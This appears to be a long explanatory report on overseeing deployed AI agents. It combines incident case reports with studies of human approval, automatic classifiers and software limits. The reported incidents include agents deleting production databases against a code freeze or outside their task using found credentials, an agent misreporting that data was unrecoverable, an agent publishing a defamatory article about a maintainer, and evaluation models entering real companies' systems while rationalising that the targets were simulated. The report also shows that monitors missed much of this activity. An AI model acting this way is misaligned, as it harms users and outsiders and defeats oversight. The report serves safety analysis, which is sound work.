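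The airline can estimate its own agent's failure rate by combining the two. It already knows how many requests the agent handles, so it only needs a clerk to check a random sample of finished requests against the database and the rulebook. If the clerk checks 300 in a week and finds six errors, the agent's true failure rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. After ten weeks at the same rate, with 60 errors in 3,000 requests, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.6%.

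## Case reports of unattended failures

A clerk who checks 300 of the airline's 10,000 weekly requests has a 3% chance of seeing any particular one. This sample is large enough to estimate how often common errors happen, but it will probably miss an error that occurs once a year. Most of what people know about rare, serious failures comes from case reports, which trace a single failure from the task to the damage.

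### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel.

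Moffatt bought flights in both directions at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed to the link and wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and had cost Moffatt money.

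Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.

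He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of $670.88, but two of its sums are off by $10.)

The facts are unusually well established, because both sides could submit evidence and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. They are weak evidence about language models, though, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. An outdated scripted reply would have misled Moffatt in the same way. Whatever technology the chatbot used, no person or system checked its reply against the page it linked to.

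### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that switching computers logged them out. According to eWeek, one user who contacted support received an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. Sam was a bot, and the company had no such rule. *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, adds that customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

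The fault was real and had no documented explanation, so the bot should have passed the question to a person. Failing that, checking that every policy in the email appeared in the company's documents could have stopped it from being sent. The bot's human name also gave the customer less reason to doubt the answer. The evidence is thin because the wording of the email comes from a since-deleted Reddit post.

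### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, although he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database, Fortune (2025) reports, but he recovered the data. LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback had worked after all.

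The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation protects live data even when an agent doesn't follow its instructions. Lemkin's case is also a reason to test whether a backup works before accepting an agent's report that data is lost.

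### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

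The agent found that some login details did not match. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

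The volume's backups disappeared with it, because Railway kept them on the same volume. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover PocketOS's data. The company later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reports for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The rental companies therefore had a chaotic weekend but did not permanently lose the three months of records that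 early accounts described as lost.

Railway also changed its software. Someone who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command had no such protection. Railway now delays deletions by either route, and deletions of backups, for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as an admission of some responsibility.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects, but with a token for the live system, the agent could presumably still have deleted that system's database. A token that only allowed changes to web addresses would have been safer.

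Crane and Abdelwahab also each put most of the blame elsewhere. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and says much less about his own company's decisions to leave a token where the agent could read it and to keep no recent backup with another provider. Abdelwahab emphasises the agent's poor judgement. But they agree on the token, the single command and the immediate deletion, so those details are fairly reliable.

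Other customers shouldn't count on a similar rescue. A Railway user called persone950, in *Database Recovery*, asked for help after deleting a live database by mistake. An automated reply stated that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions. (The reply came from a bot, so it may not describe the company's policy accurately.)

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting tool for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the software faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. He had also reserved the task as practice for beginners.

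Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded by looking up his past work and personal information. It then published an article on its own website that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It also posted a link to the article in the public discussion of the rejected code.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, the assistant software that Shapira and colleagues had tested. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog about its work so that the operator would have fewer messages to read. The agent could consult the operator, but when it reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality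 included the line "Don't stand down". By the operator's account, nobody read the article before it went online.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. In his next post, he wrote that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew its report. The agent apologised, but its article stayed up, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the article was published. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut it down, and its account became inactive.

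The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh found that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. He estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Willison (2026) also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily have told it to. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticised the coverage as too credulous. The activity log doesn't include the operator's messages, so it can't show whether the agent acted alone.

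Whether the agent was ordered to attack someone or did so on its own matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn how agents fail. If it was following an order, it was misused, and a better approval process for the operator would not have helped. Shambaugh argues that the distinction hardly matters because harassment becomes easy either way, which is true for the victims.

### Tests that reached real companies

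Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by giving them a fictional company to break into and secret information to find. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

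In all four, Anthropic's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the tests. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the first three incidents:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What was true | What happened |
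|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company, but part of the exercise | An unrelated company with the same name as the fictional one | It copied user data and carried on after recognising the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An elaborate simulation | The real public repository for Python software | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
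| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Unrelated real systems | It entered one company's system, then stopped when it recognised the system as real |

Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only briefly and does not consider it more severe.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models believed what they had been told. In September it withdrew that explanation, which it had based largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

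The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments on Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. The researchers then replayed part of the run with stronger signs that the target was real. At one point in the run, these signs raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It abandoned the original plan every time only when the text stated outright that the target was on the live internet.

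Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a message about which systems were in scope immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier. An airline can't assume that a rule given at the start of a long conversation will still have its full effect at the end.

The internal model decided to stop its attack, but when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. One good outcome from an inconsistent agent is weak evidence that it will behave well again, as the repeated tests of customer service agents also showed.

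Anthropic had not verified that the tests were sealed off, and nobody was watching them live. It had also turned off the safeguards that ship with its products, as is usual in such tests. It later checked what some of those safeguards would have done. The software behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reviews records after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had treated as true the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

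Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for giving up on impossible tasks. It instead released a version trained without them, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations, added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and arranged for METR to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Newer models did better, but still did so in 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, since the models correctly identified this environment as simulated and the test software was designed to provoke them.

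Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

### What agents write about their own failures

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane published the reply as a written confession. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

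A language model generates an explanation like this in the same way as any other reply, from the preceding text. By then that text includes a deletion and a question from an upset user, so an apology is likely whatever caused the error. Investigators can use logs to confirm that nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, but not that it "guessed" or that a program panicked.

Even the checkable parts of an agent's account can be misleading. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. One rule the PocketOS agent said it broke prohibits destructive git commands, which change the saved history of a project's code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, so the agent may have confessed to breaking a rule that didn't apply. That finding is more useful to whoever writes the next set of rules than the confession itself.

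The experiments on Mythos 5 measured how much such answers depend on the question. When researchers asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when they described its answer as a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

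After an incident, the airline should therefore reconstruct events from its record of tool calls and database changes. The agent's explanation may suggest where to look, but the airline shouldn't report it to a regulator as the cause.

### How many incidents there are

Public databases collect cases like these, but they can't provide a failure rate. The AI Incident Database lists the Cursor support bot as incident 1039, from April 2025, and its *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, from April 2026. Those numbers are 430 apart, but the numbering covers every kind of AI incident, not just those involving agents running unattended.

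Nobody has a matching count of the tasks that went well, so the failure rate is unknown. Even if all 430 had been agent failures, the rate would be about one in 2,300 if agents had done a million tasks, and one in 2.3 million if they had done a billion. A rise in the count could also come from wider use or more thorough reporting.

The entries need checking. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The page labels its summary as AI-generated, so the error may itself have come from an AI whose output no one reviewed.

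Anthropic's July review is one of the few case reports that give the total number of runs. It found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were repeats of one test that hit the same company, and the review missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, covering many other kinds of work, found nothing else as severe. The airline can't estimate its own failure rate from these figures, because the models had been instructed to break into something.

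The review does show that intrusions can go unreported. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so a count based on complaints would have missed them.

News coverage distorts the picture further because it favours dramatic failures. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) is about a bot that misstated a login rule, and Lemkin also used "went rogue" for the deletion of a database. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't due has no reason to contact a journalist. The airline's most frequent errors may therefore be ones that case reports almost never include.

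### The barriers missing most often

These cases show where no barrier was in place to stop a failure, but not how much any one barrier reduces the risk, because nobody has recorded the same details for systems that ran without trouble.

The most serious gap was the lack of a limit that worked regardless of what the model did. Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's rules were instructions to the model, and the software around it still allowed the forbidden action. In Anthropic's tests, the model was told that its environment was sealed, but nobody had verified this. The repairs put the limits into software by separating databases, delaying deletions and halting runs that reach the internet. Similarly, the airline's booking system should refuse any cancellation that breaks the rules, and the agent's credentials should work only for its job.

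Where the harm came from words, nothing reliable checked them before they reached the public. A comparison with the company's own documents would probably have caught both the bereavement rule and the one-device rule. It would not have stopped the article about Shambaugh, which needed a person to read it, or a rule against publishing anything about a named individual. (Experiments have tested how often human approvers catch errors.)

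Both deleted databases were restored from copies that the agent had not destroyed. At PocketOS this was partly luck, because the customer didn't know the copies existed. Before launch, a company should confirm that it can restore its data without the agent's help and that the agent can't reach any credential that can delete the backups.

Failures also lasted longer when they harmed outsiders. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because his own business had stopped working. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had entered other companies' systems. An airline will quickly notice if its booking system goes down, but not if its agent pays the wrong refunds, so it needs someone to check the refunds.

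A delay would give that person time to act. If the payment system held every refund for 48 hours and a misread storm rule produced 3,000 wrong refunds over a weekend, staff who checked the queue first thing on Monday could still cancel most of them.

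## Experiments on human approval and automatic checks

Holding refunds for 48 hours helps only if the clerk who checks the queue notices the wrong ones. The airline's $190 threshold for reviewing refunds was based on the assumption that a clerk catches 80% of errors. In experiments where people approved an agent's actions, they caught between 5% and 75% of the bad ones. The share depended on how many requests they had already approved, how common bad requests were and what the screen showed.

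### One dangerous command in a routine session

Claude Code can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how carefully people read these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

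The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
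| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command if either the reviewer or the classifier objected would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is barely more than the classifier would have caught alone, because the reviewer was so inattentive.

Testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline, called approval fatigue, may partly reflect that the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked faster. If the airline's clerks caught 13.6% of wrong refunds, checking would be worthwhile only above about $1,100 under the break-even formula. If they caught 5%, the threshold would be $3,000.

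In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans and click through prompts. That may be right, but most prompts are for safe commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A user who rejects a plan may also just want something different.

People turn the prompts off, which is better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar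 prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly.

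The first pass is quick and blocks anything doubtful. A slower second pass reconsiders only what the first one flagged. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

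In one such case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The airline's agent could make the same mistake when a customer with two bookings writes "cancel my flight". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the agent is blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software hands control to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the run.

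### Weighing the comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer working on a live system. The test may also have made the classifier look more accurate than it is. A command swapped in from outside has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier's main job is to block what the user didn't ask for. Real overreach arises from the task itself and is harder to recognise, which may be why the miss rate on the 52 real cases was higher than the 11% in this study.

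Ambiguous requests are even harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Readers can infer little from that figure about ordinary work, or from the 89% figure about unclear requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Flagging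 more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower the 2.4% without making the mode safer.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that a classifier does better than a tired person clicking through approval prompts, but not that it does better than a careful expert making one important decision. Anthropic doesn't make that second claim, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

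### What reviewers see

People judge an agent's requests better when the approval prompt includes the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which seems fine unless the reviewer knows it contains the raw invoices.

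| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Real reviewers would probably do worse than any of these groups, because they see far more than 12 requests and far fewer bad ones.

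Better information doesn't help if people approve the action anyway. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some participants may have wanted the extras, since most participants approved a phone call to confirm the flight.

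A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mostly because they said yes when the assistant asked. The comparison is not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. The lesson for the airline is to decide as much as possible beforehand, since a rule that the agent may never pay a refund to a new card protects better than a rule that it must ask a clerk.

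Reviewers also miss errors that leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that made a test fail, but often missed those that passed the available tests, despite being highly confident. Most wrong refunds also leave no visible sign, because the payment goes through normally.

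A clearer account of the agent's work can make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier round, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. A clerk should therefore see the booking record as well as the agent's summary of it.

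### Automation bias in medicine

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

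When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a link to the airline's rulebook could make a clerk more likely to approve a misread rule.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in real systems, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to ordinary practice. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors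 who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

A missing warning can mislead people too. On scans where an AI had failed to mark a cancer, ten experienced readers found 39% of the cancers when they used the AI and 71% when they didn't. If the airline's software labels a refund "checks passed", a clerk may look at it less closely.

### Where review works

Human review of AI output has also succeeded in large trials. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, radiologists working with an AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and cancers appeared between screenings no more often than with double reading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with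 AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, but pathologists adopted its error with harmful effect in only 12. Its help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477.

Sánchez suggests that review works when the task is narrow and the AI points to something the doctor can check quickly, such as one spot on a scan. To check a whole diagnosis, a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. This would explain why doctors scored 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it fits other findings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research indicating that AI explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also helps.

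Reviewing AI drafts properly takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them, and the drafts did not consistently save time.

The airline should therefore give its clerks few cases and narrow questions. They should be asked something they can look up, such as "Did the airline cancel flight 212 on 3 May?", because a clerk can easily answer "Approve this refund?" without checking anything. For a sample of cases, the clerk should decide before seeing what the agent proposed. The airline can also measure its clerks as Anthropic measured the testers, by adding fake wrong refunds to the queue and making sure they are never paid. The share of these that clerks catch shows how well the human check works.

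### When one model checks another

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired as a human does, but it may fail on the same cases as the agent it checks. The auto mode classifier is a Claude model that reviews another Claude model's actions, and models trained on similar text by similar methods can misread a rule in the same way.

*SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer on the same harmful tasks in two roles. As a reviewer, each model had to answer "stop" or "proceed", and as an agent it could carry the task out. One model carried out the harmful task in 227 of 448 cases (51%) as an agent, and would have let 29 through (6.5%) as a reviewer. If the two failures were independent, harm would get past the reviewer in about 3.3% of tasks. The actual figure was 6% (27 tasks), because the agent carried out nearly all the tasks that the reviewer would have passed.

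The reviewer would still have stopped 200 of the 227 harmful actions. But an airline that estimated the remaining harm by multiplying the two failure rates would have predicted only about half of it. Human and automatic checks can also miss the same commands. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Using a checker model from another company may reduce the overlap. Giving the checker different evidence probably helps more, because some harm can't be seen in the request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. A model then compares what changed with what the user asked for, and the software either keeps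 the result or restores the earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested the trial run on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroyed files. With auto mode's built-in check, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When the trial run replaced that check, 6.9% did. The trial run wrongly blocked 2% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The 62.7% figure does not measure the product that Anthropic sells, because the test used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and a small Chinese model as the agent.

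The airline's booking software could do the same with a cancellation. It would work out the result without saving it, then show the checker that seat 14C would become free and $400 would go back to the customer's card. Unlike the agent's description, this preview can't differ from what is about to happen.

### Limits in the airline's own software

Other safeguards don't depend on human or AI judgement. The first is to give the agent few permissions. In *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), the engineer Suman Debnath recommends giving an agent its own access rights, as for any separate piece of software, instead of those of the person who started it. While a customer is only asking questions, the airline's agent needs just the six look-up tools, with access limited to that customer's bookings. The scaffold can add the cancellation tool when she asks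 to cancel and remove it afterwards. These restrictions stop the agent from deleting records it should never touch, and they limit what an attacker can achieve through prompt injection. However, an agent with permission to change a customer's booking can still move it to the wrong day.

Checks in ordinary code catch actions that break a definite rule. The payment system can refuse any refund larger than the fare minus refunds already made. That comparison stops the $4,000 refund on a $400 ticket and a second payment of the same refund. Code can test three of the airline's four grounds for cancellation, because the booking system records when the customer booked, whether the airline cancelled the flight and which cabin she is in. The fourth, whether her insurance covers the reason, needs judgement. The airline can let the agent act alone on the first three and send cases that depend on the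 fourth to a clerk.

Code can also block a false "your refund is on its way" message, but it can't verify a paragraph about baggage, so answers still need to be checked against the rulebook.

Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from errors that pass every other check. Suppose the agent normally pays 100 refunds a day, at $400 each, and the software caps it at 200 refunds a day. If the agent misreads the storm rule and tries to pay 3,000 wrong refunds over a weekend, the cap cuts the loss from $1.2 million to $160,000. But many customers are owed refunds after a storm, so requests above the cap should go to staff instead of being refused. A separate limit for each customer would catch someone who collects a $100 certificate five times in a week.

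### Delays and undo

A delay makes some irreversible actions reversible, as Railway's 48-hour wait does for deletions. When the agent cancels a seat on a full flight, the booking software could keep the seat off sale for an hour, so that a customer who meant her other booking can get it back. The software could also hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. A delay doesn't suit a customer whose flight leaves in two hours, and it helps only if someone can spot the mistake in time. The customer often can if the confirmation message comes from the booking system and tells her how to reverse the change.

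Undoing an action afterwards works only inside systems that the airline controls. Wu and colleagues also tested a method that let the agent make changes and then reverse them. On one set of tasks, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval, because a password can't be recalled once it has been sent. The airline should check messages containing personal data before they are sent, and rely on undo only for its own records.

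### When to hand over to a person

Escalation is for requests that the agent shouldn't decide and no fixed rule can settle. Debnath suggests letting an agent work alone until a trigger brings in a person, such as a high cost, low confidence or access to sensitive data. The airline could also escalate any claim that rests on a document and any customer who asks for a human. Low confidence should be the weakest of these triggers, because some accurate agents' confidence barely distinguishes their failures from their successes.

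Sending more cases to people can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as limited, with each referral using some of it. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a week and makes 100 errors, 60 of them in the 300 riskiest requests. A clerk who reviews only those 300 and catches 80% of the errors in them stops 48. If the airline sent all 10,000 requests for review and the catch rate fell to 40%, the clerks would stop only 40 errors while reviewing 33 times as many requests. The fall to 40% is an assumption, and the paper did not test human reviewers, but the tester study suggests that a large drop is realistic.

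Similarly, Microsoft told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

When no clerk is on duty at night, the agent should tell the customer when a person will reply and leave the booking unchanged until then. For customers who can't wait, such as one whose flight leaves at six, the airline needs a night clerk or a phone line. Claude Code ends the run when no user is present, which is safe for a half-written program but would leave a stranded passenger without help.

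### From shadow running to full traffic

Tests before launch miss some kinds of request, so the airline should introduce the agent to customers gradually. Debnath describes four stages in which the agent first shadows human staff, then assists them, then acts alone within limits, and finally acts fully on its own.

In shadow running, clerks decide without seeing the agent's drafts, and the airline then examines the cases where the two differ. This stage harms no customer and avoids automation bias. The assisting stage provides much weaker evidence. Tired clerks would approve many wrong drafts, so a 97% approval rate doesn't mean that 97% of the drafts are right. The airline should keep some requests in shadow running throughout.

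The agent can start by acting alone on 1% of requests, chosen at random. The table applies the 3/n rule to three weeks at each level, assuming a clerk checks every request and finds no failures.

| Share of requests | Requests a week | Clerk hours a week to check them all | Highest plausible failure rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 0.01% |

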